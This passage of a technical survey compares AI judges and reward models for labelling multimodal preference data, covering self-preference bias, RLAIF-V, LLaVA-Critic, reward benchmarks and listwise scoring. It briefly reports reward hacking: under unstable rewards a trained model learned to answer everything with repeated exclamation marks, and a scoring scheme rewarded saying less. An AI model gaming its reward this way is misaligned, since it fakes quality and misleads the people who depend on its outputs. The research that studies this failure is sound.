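| Answers from | Same-family judge | Other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
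| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi show the same bias toward their own families when the comparison holds the answers fixed. Controlling for human labels on a subset of the pairs hardly changed this estimate. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi unbiased, at −0.4. That measure is affected by the quality of the answers, and the other judges also found Qwen's answers good and Yi's weak.

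Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave the tokens in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the preference by 61%. The true preference may also be larger than the table shows, because the judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answer order changed, and counting all of those pairs as ties hides any family preference in them.

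Koyama and colleagues found the same tendency in multimodal judges. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, then all twelve scored every caption. After adjustment for how generously each model scored and how well it wrote, every model favoured its own captions. InternVL2.5-8B showed the strongest preference, rating its own captions 3.02 standard deviations above the average judge's rating, which is close to the largest value possible with twelve judges. This measure does not show how many points the judge added, because even a tiny difference can produce a large value if the other eleven judges agree closely.

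Judges also favoured some models other than themselves. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, favoured GPT-4o's captions as well as its own. Combining the scores of several judges reduced the bias.

Other studies find weaker or less consistent self-preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone.

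*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro checked answers in long Chinese dialogues against a list of specific requirements. They scored answers from their own model family only 0.4 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Either of two differences from Awuni and colleagues' study could explain this result. The judges are much newer than the four in that study, and each decided whether an answer met one stated requirement, which depends less on taste than choosing the better of two whole answers.

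Family preference matters most when the candidates come from several models, as in VLFeedback. If one model writes all the candidates for a prompt, none can win because of its family, but the pairs are harder to judge. On generated images, Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model.

### RLAIF-V: one claim at a time

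RLAIF-V takes all its candidates from the model in training and uses only open models to label them. An open model of 2024 was poor at rating whole answers, so Yu and colleagues gave it smaller questions:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions.
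3. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. An open multimodal model, the labeller, looks at the image and gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
5. The answer loses a point for every claim where "no" is more probable.

For an answer y with claims c₁ to c_m, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\right]$$

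where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, and Yu and colleagues kept at most two random pairs per prompt.

The four answers about bicycles show what this score rewards. Suppose that the middle bicycle is green and the labeller gets every question right.

| Answer | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | There are three; the blue one is on the left; the blue one has a basket | 0 |
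| B | There are three | 0 |
| C | There are three; the green one is in the middle; the green one has a basket | −1 |
| D | There are two; neither has a basket | −2 |

The incomplete answer B now beats the false answer C, though they tied in the earlier pointwise example. But B also ties with A, which answered the whole question. The score doesn't measure completeness, so short answers are safest. To keep the model from learning to say less, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs whose chosen answer was too short, until chosen and rejected answers differed in average length by less than one word.

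This method is pointwise because the labeller never sees two answers together, so the order of the answers and the addition of another candidate cannot affect the labels. It requires more calls, although each reply is a single word. Four answers with eight claims each need 32 questions, while pairwise judging with order swaps needs 12 comparisons. The score depends only on whether "yes" or "no" is more probable, so a plain text reply should give almost the same labels. A developer could therefore use the method with a proprietary judge that returns only text.

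Scoring answers by subtracting a point for each false claim worked better than scoring them by the share of claims that were false. In the supplement to the later conference version, *RLAIF-V* (2025), people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs based on counts and 83.3% of those based on shares. One likely reason is that adding obvious true claims to an answer lowers the share without removing any errors.

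### Did the open labels work?

Yu and colleagues trained two models with DPO, collecting new answers and labels in each of four rounds. A larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, labelled LLaVA 1.5's answers, while OmniLMM labelled its own. The results are now dated, but they showed that a model could improve without labels from a stronger one. The two middle columns give the share of answers containing a hallucination, so lower is better. MMStar is a general test of visual ability.

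| Model | Object HalBench | Human evaluation | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 33.3 |
| After RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 35.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 39.7 |
| After RLAIF-V, labelling itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 40.9 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 50.4 |

Both trained models hallucinated less than GPT-4V on these tests, though GPT-4V scored much higher on MMStar. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of overall answer quality, the trained OmniLMM beat GPT-4V only 28.3% of the time.

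*RLAIF-V* reports that training did not harm other abilities, but tests in *LLaVA-Critic* contradict this. Training LLaVA 1.5 with RLAIF-V improved its score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, from 1.94 to 3.04, but lowered its MME perception score from 1510.7 to 1362.7 and its MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 26.7. A method that penalises only false claims can make a model more careful but less useful.

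A separate experiment by Yu and colleagues compared ways of labelling, using the same amount of training data for each.

| Labels | People agreed | Object HalBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| One overall score, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Claims, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings, from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on the open labeller's overall scores barely reduced the share of answers with hallucinations, from 54.5% to 53.1%. Splitting answers into claims, with the same labeller, reduced the rate to 20.6%, which is strong evidence for the method.

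The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker. VLFeedback contains other models' answers, which seem to be less effective to learn from. When Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in an RLAIF-V dataset with human-written corrections, hallucination after training rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the corrections were more accurate. Some of the advantage over GPT-4V's labels therefore probably depended on who wrote the answers. The scoring of agreement was also lenient, because a pair counted as agreement if people thought the chosen answer was at least as good as the other. All three figures for open labellers are multiples of 1/30, so the sample may have been as small as 30 pairs, too few to distinguish 96.7% from 92.3%.

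The trained model could also judge its own answers, scoring each by how much the answer's log-probability had changed since the start of DPO. Yu and colleagues divided this score by the answer's length because the raw score favoured short answers. Using the length-adjusted score to pick the best of 32 answers further reduced LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, from 10.5% to 6.8%.

### LLaVA-Critic: an open judge taught by GPT-4o

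RLAIF-V checks facts, but a developer may also want to know whether an answer is helpful, clear or complete. *LLaVA-Critic* describes an open model trained to judge answers more generally, either one at a time or in pairs. It learned from about 113,000 examples:

| Examples | Source of the verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | GPT-4o's scores | 72,782 |
| Pairs with a winner | GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 20,000 |
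| Pairs with a winner | People | 15,100 |
| Ties | Identical GPT-4V ratings in VLFeedback | 5,000 |

For single answers, GPT-4o gave the score and explained it, following prompts from seven benchmarks that use GPT models as graders. For pairs, the verdict already existed, and GPT-4o only wrote a reason for it. If GPT-4V had picked the wrong answer, GPT-4o still had to justify that choice, so the judge may have learned to write convincing justifications for some wrong verdicts.

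The team reduced this risk by using only VLFeedback pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6, which excluded pairs separated by a single point on one aspect. The 5,000 ties gave the judge examples of two equally good answers, which most preference datasets leave out.

The team then trained two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, as judges. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.364 to 0.732 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.634 to 0.754 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The tests used the kinds of prompt the judges had trained on, so they mainly show that the judges learned to copy GPT-4o.

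Agreement with people is the more useful test. The next table shows it for 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, where people compare models' answers, and for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which the judge was not trained for.

| Judge | Arena pairs, no ties | Chen: pairs, no ties | Chen: score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained | 64.0% | 55.0% | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 72.2% | 68.9% | 0.314 |
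| LLaVA-OneVision 72B, untrained | 70.8% | 70.1% | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 73.6% | 71.5% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 73.6% | 0.439 |

The large version came close to GPT-4o at comparing answers but was weaker at scoring them, although nearly two-thirds of its training examples were scores. It already had most of its pairwise ability before this training. The smaller version gained much more, so this kind of training seems most worthwhile for a judge that has to be cheap to run.

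### Using LLaVA-Critic to label pairs for DPO

To label data, the *LLaVA-Critic* team sampled five answers per prompt from the model in training and had the judge compare all 20 ordered pairs. Let a_ij be the score of answer j relative to answer i when i comes first. The reward for answer i is

$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The first sum covers the comparisons where i comes second, and the second sum covers its rivals' scores when i comes first. As in Swap-Pair, a constant preference for one position cancels out. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form the preference pair, so each prompt gives one pair with a wide reward gap.

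After three rounds of DPO, LLaVA-OneVision 7B improved on all six of the team's benchmarks. But an untrained copy of the same model did nearly as well as the judge:

| Judge used for labelling | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained | 98.6 | 66.6 | 3.79 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 97.5 | 64.1 | 4.01 |
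| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 |

On WildVision-Bench, the untrained judge's labels raised the score by 12.6 points, compared with 13.3 for LLaVA-Critic's. Comparing each answer with four others in both orders may have made up for much of the untrained judge's weakness. LLaVA-Critic's small extra gain should be read with caution because GPT models grade these benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic was trained on scores that GPT-4o gave using the same benchmarks' prompts. The reward model trained on human labels did best on hallucination.

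The team did not train a model on GPT-4o's labels for comparison, so the experiment shows that an open judge can be useful but not that it can replace GPT-4o.

### Trained and general judges in 2026

Newer open judges are mostly pointwise reward models, which return a single number for each answer. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) introduced an early example with 7 billion parameters, which scored 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, the same as GPT-4o. *BaseReward* (2025) introduced a stronger model of the same size.

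*DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with general ones on three benchmarks. VL-RewardBench consists mostly of hallucination pairs. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 usable pairs on subjects from safety to coding, and the best models scored only 72% on it when it was introduced (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025). MM-RLHF-RewardBench has just 170 items, including some about video.

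| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 70.2% | 75.3% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general) | 66.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic 8B | 41.2% | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Skywork-VL Reward 7B | 73.1% | 74.4% | 65.9% |
| BaseReward 7B | 82.2% | 72.8% | 91.8% |
| DT2IT-MRM 8B | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Small trained models often beat GPT-5.2 on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but only Zhang and colleagues' models beat it on Multimodal RewardBench. GPT-5.2 scored 99.8% on safety and did better than DT2IT-MRM on knowledge and coding. However, it matched human judgments on only 57.5% of general preference pairs, compared with 71.6% for DT2IT-MRM.

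DT2IT-MRM still relies heavily on a proprietary judge, GPT-5.2, which labelled over a third of its training pairs. The small model outscored GPT-5.2 partly because GPT-5.2 had reference answers when labelling but not when tested.

General models score higher in other studies. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, which used a sample of Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat DT2IT-MRM's 79.3%. GPT-5.4 without rubrics also beat it in the study by Yu, Hong and colleagues. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be a worse judge than GPT-4.1, so the prompt or the sample probably explains some of the difference in their scores. On VL-RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.5% is also higher than the score of every trained model in the table, though it may be inflated by contamination.

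Trained reward models do worse on Hu and colleagues' newer benchmark. For generated images, UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with people on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 64.1% for the general open model Qwen3-VL-32B and 70.5% for GPT-5. EditReward, which specialises in edited images, was the only reward model to beat Qwen3-VL-32B, by 67.2% to 66.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the reward models were trained on images from older generators and judge those from newer generators poorly. They did not test DT2IT-MRM or BaseReward.

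### How a test can flatter a judge

Some published scores are unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' results for VL-RewardBench, BaseReward beats DT2IT-MRM on all three parts of the benchmark (68.6% against 63.0%, 92.2% against 91.3% and 81.8% against 76.7%), yet its overall accuracy is lower, which can't happen if both models judged the same pairs. The BaseReward figures come from its developers, and Zhang and colleagues could not rerun the model because it isn't public.

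R1-Reward is a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning before comparing two answers. Its developers reported a score of 71.4% on VL-RewardBench, but the released model scored 50.8% when Zhang and colleagues ran it. They say that the original test always put the preferred answer first and used unreliable code to extract verdicts.

Fixing the order turns position bias into accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on a share f of pairs whatever the answers contain, and is right with probability a on the rest. Then

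$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{chosen first}} = f + (1 - f)\,a, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{random order}} = \frac{f}{2} + (1 - f)\,a$$

With f = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the judge cannot tell which answer is better, but it scores 70% when the chosen answer always comes first and 50% when the order is random. The same fixed order would lower the score of a judge that favours the second answer. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting both verdicts.

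Position bias probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues found that R1-Reward often got stuck repeating itself, so many of its replies contained no extractable verdict. In their tests it was right on only 27.5% of coding pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that replies without a verdict counted as wrong. R1-Reward may therefore be better at comparing answers than 50.8% implies. But the failed replies still matter in practice, because a labelling pipeline needs usable verdicts.

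### From benchmark scores to better models

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on existing datasets, which allows a rough comparison of open and proprietary labels. The model trained on 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs, which have open labels, was right on 73.2% of all the pairs in the three benchmarks. The model trained on 317,000 VLFeedback pairs, which have proprietary labels, was right on 72.7%. The RLAIF-V model did much better on VL-RewardBench (77.9% against 63.4%), which has many pairs that test for hallucination, the problem RLAIF-V was designed to reduce. The VLFeedback model did better on the other two benchmarks.

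Judges that score higher on a benchmark are often more useful. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight outputs and found a correlation above 0.8 between a judge's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its picks. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%.

The link between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting model is less dependable for DPO. Skywork-VL Reward beats InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward by 7.3 points on VL-RewardBench, but when Zhang and colleagues used each to label training data for LLaVA-OneVision, the InternLM judge produced the better model on all three of their tests. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, the model scored 78.7 before training, 82.5 after training with the InternLM judge's labels, and 80.6 with Skywork's. Even best-of-N selection can lower scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored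 57.8 on MM-Vet without a judge and 54.9 when Skywork-VL Reward chose among four answers.

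## Does a judge trained to score several answers together do better?

Most trained reward models score one answer at a time. *You Only Judge Once* describes a reward model that reads all the answers in one sequence and scores each one separately. Chang and colleagues showed that prompted judges can change their choice between two answers when a worse one is added, so reading answers together carries a risk as well as a possible benefit.

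### One sequence, one score per answer

The researchers built the model on Molmo2-4B, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The model processes the image or video, the question, and then all the answers, with a separator between them, in a single pass. At the last token of each answer, a small network converts the model's internal state into a score r. That token is a natural place to read the score because it can draw on the whole answer and everything before it.

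Training raises the score of the best answer relative to the rest, using a cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

With only a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, this becomes the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The formula is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but that model gives each answer one fixed score, whereas here a score can depend on the other answers in the sequence. If the judge reads each pair separately, its verdicts can therefore form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

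With more than two answers, the loss ignores how the model orders the answers other than the best one. Suppose the correct order of the four bicycle answers is A, B, C, D, and the model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. It gives A a probability of 0.64 of being best, so the loss is 0.44. Swapping the scores of B and C would put the false answer, C, above the incomplete one, B, but the loss would still be 0.44.

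The Plackett–Luce loss uses the whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer from all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. If the answers are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. In the bicycle example, the loss is 1.16 for the correct order and 1.97 when B and C swap scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that listwise reward models learn an absolute scale, unlike pairwise ones. The formula doesn't support this, because adding 10 to every score leaves each fraction unchanged.

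In *You Only Judge Once*, training with cross-entropy loss gave an average score of 64.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for Plackett–Luce loss. The researchers suggest that learning to identify the best answer works better than learning the whole order, but the evidence is thin. Only about 35% of the examples in the full training set had more than two answers, and the two losses are identical for the rest. Cross-entropy's overall lead also came entirely from VL-RewardBench, where it scored 6.2 points higher. Plackett–Luce was very slightly ahead on average over the other five benchmarks.

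By contrast, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found in a robotics experiment that learning from a full ranking of three options worked as well as learning from only the favourite of five.

Listwise losses can also train a model without a separate reward model. *LPOI* hides an important object in a picture, restores it in stages, and trains a vision-language model to rank the resulting images by how visible the object is. These images turn ordinary preference pairs into ranked lists without further labelling. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies listwise training to image generators.

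### Reading the picture once

A pointwise reward model normally processes the image again for every answer. If the image and question take P tokens and each answer takes a tokens, scoring N answers separately means processing N(P + a) tokens, while scoring them together takes P + Na. Ignoring other costs, the saving is

$$\text{speed-up} \approx \frac{N(P + a)}{P + Na}$$

This gives 3.9 for four 100-token answers about a 12,000-token video, but only 2.0 for four 1,000-token answers about a 2,000-token image.

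In tests with four answers, scoring them together was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them separately for video, and about twice as fast for images. With two answers, it was about 1.9 times faster. On 30 videos with between 2 and 16 answers each, the time for joint scoring hardly changed as the number of answers increased, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion. However, the researchers tested accuracy only up to four answers.

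A pointwise judge could avoid much of the repeated work by storing the processed image and reusing it for each answer. The paper compares its model only with a judge that repeats all the work for each answer, so the model's practical advantage may be smaller than reported.

### The first answer never meets the others

Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it. The first answer therefore gets the score it would have received alone, while the last answer's score may reflect all the others. Adding an answer at the end cannot change any earlier score, so the winner either stays the same or becomes the new answer. Chang and colleagues' prompted judges broke this condition. It is not guaranteed to hold when the extra answer is added at the start.

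The researchers shuffled the answers during training. This stops the model from learning, for example, that the first answer is usually best, but the scores can still depend on order. The paper reports no test of how often shuffling the same answers changes the winner.

Evidence from text suggests that such a test is needed. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) studied models that score several text candidates in one prompt. They gave an off-the-shelf model the same responses in ten random orders, and for 65.4% of prompts its top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others. A developer who built preference pairs from those scores would often have chosen a different answer if the responses had been in another order.

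Frohmann and colleagues reduced the effect of order by scoring the same candidates in two orders during training and penalising any difference between a candidate's two scores. They also trained the model to match target scores, because it could otherwise avoid the penalty by giving consistent scores unrelated to quality. This method gave the most stable decisions of the training methods they compared on all three tasks, but some dependence on order remained.

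Another remedy is to block attention between the answers. Bito, Ren and He (2026) did this in *One Pass, Any Order* for a language model that ranked 25 films for a user. They also gave every film the same position relative to the user's history. The correlation between rankings of the same films in different orders rose from 0.886 to 0.988, while ranking quality fell from 0.849 to 0.817 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model can no longer compare the candidates, so this is in effect pointwise scoring, but faster because the model reads the shared context only once.

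### Benchmarks with four answers

Most multimodal reward benchmarks contain only pairs of answers, so they can't measure how well a judge picks the best of several. *You Only Judge Once* introduced two benchmarks that can. In the versions used for the main tests, both have four answers per question, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time.

MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts based on conversations in which users had uploaded pictures. The prompts are split equally among visual questions, reasoning and safety. Eight models answered each prompt, and people ranked all eight answers. The researchers then drew four of the eight at random and kept their relative ranking.

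MR²Bench-Video began with 497 questions about 489 videos and answers from 19 models. In about 94,000 comparisons, 1,116 crowdworkers saw two answers to a question and picked the better one or declared a tie. Because these verdicts contained cycles, the researchers used a method from *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024):

1. Draw an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one for each verdict.
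2. Combine the arrows from all annotators, adding their weights where they agree.
3. Look for an order of the answers that requires removing as few arrows as possible, and remove those that create cycles.
4. Read a ranking from the arrows that remain.

If three people prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C and one prefers C to A, removing the preference for C over A leaves the ranking A, B, C. On the video data, this step reduced the number of pairwise preferences by 22%, from 57,998 to 45,036. After filtering, 495 questions remained.

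The result is consistent but not necessarily correct. Nineteen answers form 171 pairs, so if the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of answers to a question received only about one human verdict. One careless verdict that happens not to create a cycle stays in the data. This may help explain why even GPT-5 picked the top-ranked video answer only 50.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for images. (GPT-5 also wrote some of the answers in both benchmarks, so self-preference could have affected its results.)

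Thirteen judges also picked the best of four answers on the benchmarks with both pairwise and listwise prompting. In the pairwise method, each judge compared all six pairs, and the answer with the most wins was its pick. In the listwise method, each judge saw all four answers in one prompt. The table shows results for five of these judges on MR²Bench-Image.

| Judge | Six pairwise calls | One listwise call |
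|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| R1-Reward 7B | 58.8% | 40.0% |

For the three proprietary judges, the formats differed by at most 2.1 points on either benchmark, so one listwise call did about as well as six pairwise ones. R1-Reward scored 18.8 points lower with listwise judging, probably because it was trained to compare two answers. InternVL3-78B's drop of 12.9 points is harder to explain, and it did equally well in both formats on video. Without these two judges, the average difference on images is 0.2 points. The pairwise calls presented each pair in only one order, so judging both orders might have improved the pairwise results.

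### Together or separately?

To test whether reading answers together helps, the researchers trained two base models on 73,000 samples, both to score several answers together and to score each answer alone. The version that scored answers alone used the Bradley–Terry loss. VideoRewardBench, like the three benchmarks above it in the table, consists of pairs.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, separately | Molmo2-4B, together | Qwen3-VL-4B, separately | Qwen3-VL-4B, together |
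|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 57.7% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 63.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9% | 73.8% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 64.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8% | 64.3% | 58.1% | 64.9% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 41.2% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 58.8% |
| MR²Bench-Video | 37.6% | 47.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |
| Average | 54.0% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 65.1% |

Scoring answers jointly rather than separately raised Molmo2's average by 10.8 points but Qwen's by only 2.1. The two joint models did almost equally well, so Molmo2 gained more because separate scoring had worked so badly with it. Before this training, Molmo2 averaged 59.7% when prompted to compare answers in pairs. Training it to score answers separately made it a worse judge, which suggests a problem with that training run more than a general weakness of pointwise scoring.

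The Qwen results are more informative. Scoring answers separately was better on all three benchmarks of image pairs, by 2.3 to 4.1 points, but joint scoring was better by 6.8 to 9.2 points on video pairs and on both benchmarks with four answers. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer joint scoring for picking the best of several answers, but not for labelling image pairs.

According to the paper, both versions trained on the same 73,000 samples. But five of the six scores for the joint Qwen model are identical to those in the paper's main results, which it attributes to training on 436,000 samples. If that model did use more data, the extra data could explain the small advantage of joint scoring.

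The experiment also changes both the loss and the model's access to the other answers at the same time. Bito and colleagues' technique would separate the two effects by training one model with attention between the answers and one without, using the same loss for both.

Trained on all 436,000 samples, the joint Molmo2 model averaged 71.2%. At least 42% of those samples came from VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and LLaVA-Critic's training data, where AI models supplied most of the labels. VLFeedback provided about two-fifths of the samples with more than two answers, so a large part of the model's training on larger sets came from GPT-4V's listwise ratings.

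### Using the scores in GRPO

The researchers then trained Molmo2-4B to write better answers, using GRPO with four answers per prompt. They trained one version with rewards from the joint reward model and another with rewards from a model that scored answers separately. GPT-4 graded all three tests.

| Model | WildVision | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
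| Joint rewards | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Separate rewards | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Joint rewards clearly improved the model, and its results on 24 standard benchmarks held steady. But the comparison with separate rewards is weak because the two versions were trained with different settings. The joint version updated all the weights of its language model, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty of 0.05 for moving away from the original model. The reported separate version trained only a small set of added weights, with half the learning rate and a penalty of 0.02.

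The researchers tried four configurations with separate rewards and reported the most stable one. In one configuration, the model learned to answer everything with repeated exclamation marks. In another, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. They conclude that separate rewards are unstable, but none of the four configurations used the joint version's settings. The two that failed also had a weaker penalty, which makes this kind of failure more likely.

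In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) compared separate scoring with joint ranking under the same training settings, though their judge was prompted, not trained for the task. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems, with a bonus for good reasoning. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, either scored each answer alone or ranked together all the answers whose result was correct, with ties allowed. Their main measure, the share of answers with a correct result and reasoning that supports it, was 47.4% without a judge, 52.3% with separate scores and 54.7% with rankings.

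More than half of the 2.4-point lead came from one of the five benchmarks. The rewards also differed in that only the separate scores could give wrong answers some credit. The judge saw only text, so it could not detect a misread picture in either format.

### Ranking camera frames for a robot

Listwise labels can also teach a robot what progress looks like. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each of 182 rounds:

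1. The arm attempts the task for 500 time steps, and the program saves the camera frames.
2. The program draws four random groups of three, four or five frames from everything saved so far.
3. GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary vision-language model, ranks each group by visible progress, such as how far the drawer is open.
4. A small image network learns from all the rankings so far to score single frames, using the Plackett–Luce loss.
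5. These scores become the rewards for training the arm's controller.

The labels are listwise, but the reward they produce is pointwise because the network takes one frame at a time as input. Katkuri and colleagues compared this method with splitting each ranking into pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss, and with asking GPT-5.6 Luna about pairs directly. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses one call to describe two frames and another to choose between them. The table shows average success over five runs.

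| Labels and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs, one call | 89% | 39% | 38% |
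| Pairs, two calls (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |

No format was clearly best. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size did well on every task, but picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours rankings. Success rates for the same method on the same task also ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. Only one of the nine comparisons between Plackett–Luce and split rankings was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.405).

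The cited theory predicts that keeping rankings whole works better, given enough data that fits the Plackett–Luce model. Forced rankings of nearly identical frames may not fit that model well. The prompt required a complete order even when differences were subtle, whereas RL-VLM-F let the judge say it was unsure.

Rankings and single-call pairs each took 728 calls per run. Rankings of five implied ten times as many pairwise labels from those calls, but the robot did not learn noticeably better. Misreading one frame can put several of those pairs in the wrong order, so they are less informative than the same number of independent judgments.

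The choice of frames may matter more than the format. In a smaller test with one ranking of three frames per round, the success rate for opening the drawer was 27% with random frames and 93% with frames chosen to show different stages of the task. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gap is far larger than any between the loss functions on that task.

Sending only selected comparisons to a more reliable judge can also save calls to it. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used a lightweight model to label most pairs of robot video segments and sent some of the uncertain ones to a more reliable labeller. They matched the performance of methods that used the reliable labeller throughout, with 50–80% fewer of its labels.

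## Do labels improve when two formats must agree?

A developer who doubts a label from one format can check it with another. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale to train DT2IT-MRM, the small reward model that beat GPT-5.2 on three benchmarks. They had GPT-5.2 score all the answers to a prompt together and then score each one alone. They included a pair of answers in the dataset only if the same answer scored higher both times.

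### From a prompt to preference pairs

The pipeline, from April 2026, has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that already have a reference answer. They cover everyday pictures, charts, documents, science, mathematics and safety.
2. Pick one of six models at random for each prompt and have it write several answers, with settings that make the answers vary.
3. Show GPT-5.2 the image, the question, the reference answer and all the candidates, and have it score them together.
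4. If every answer scored badly, add a better one from a proprietary model that has seen the reference answer. If every answer scored well, add noise to the image and have the original model answer again, which gives worse answers.
5. Have GPT-5.2 score each answer on its own, and keep the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order.

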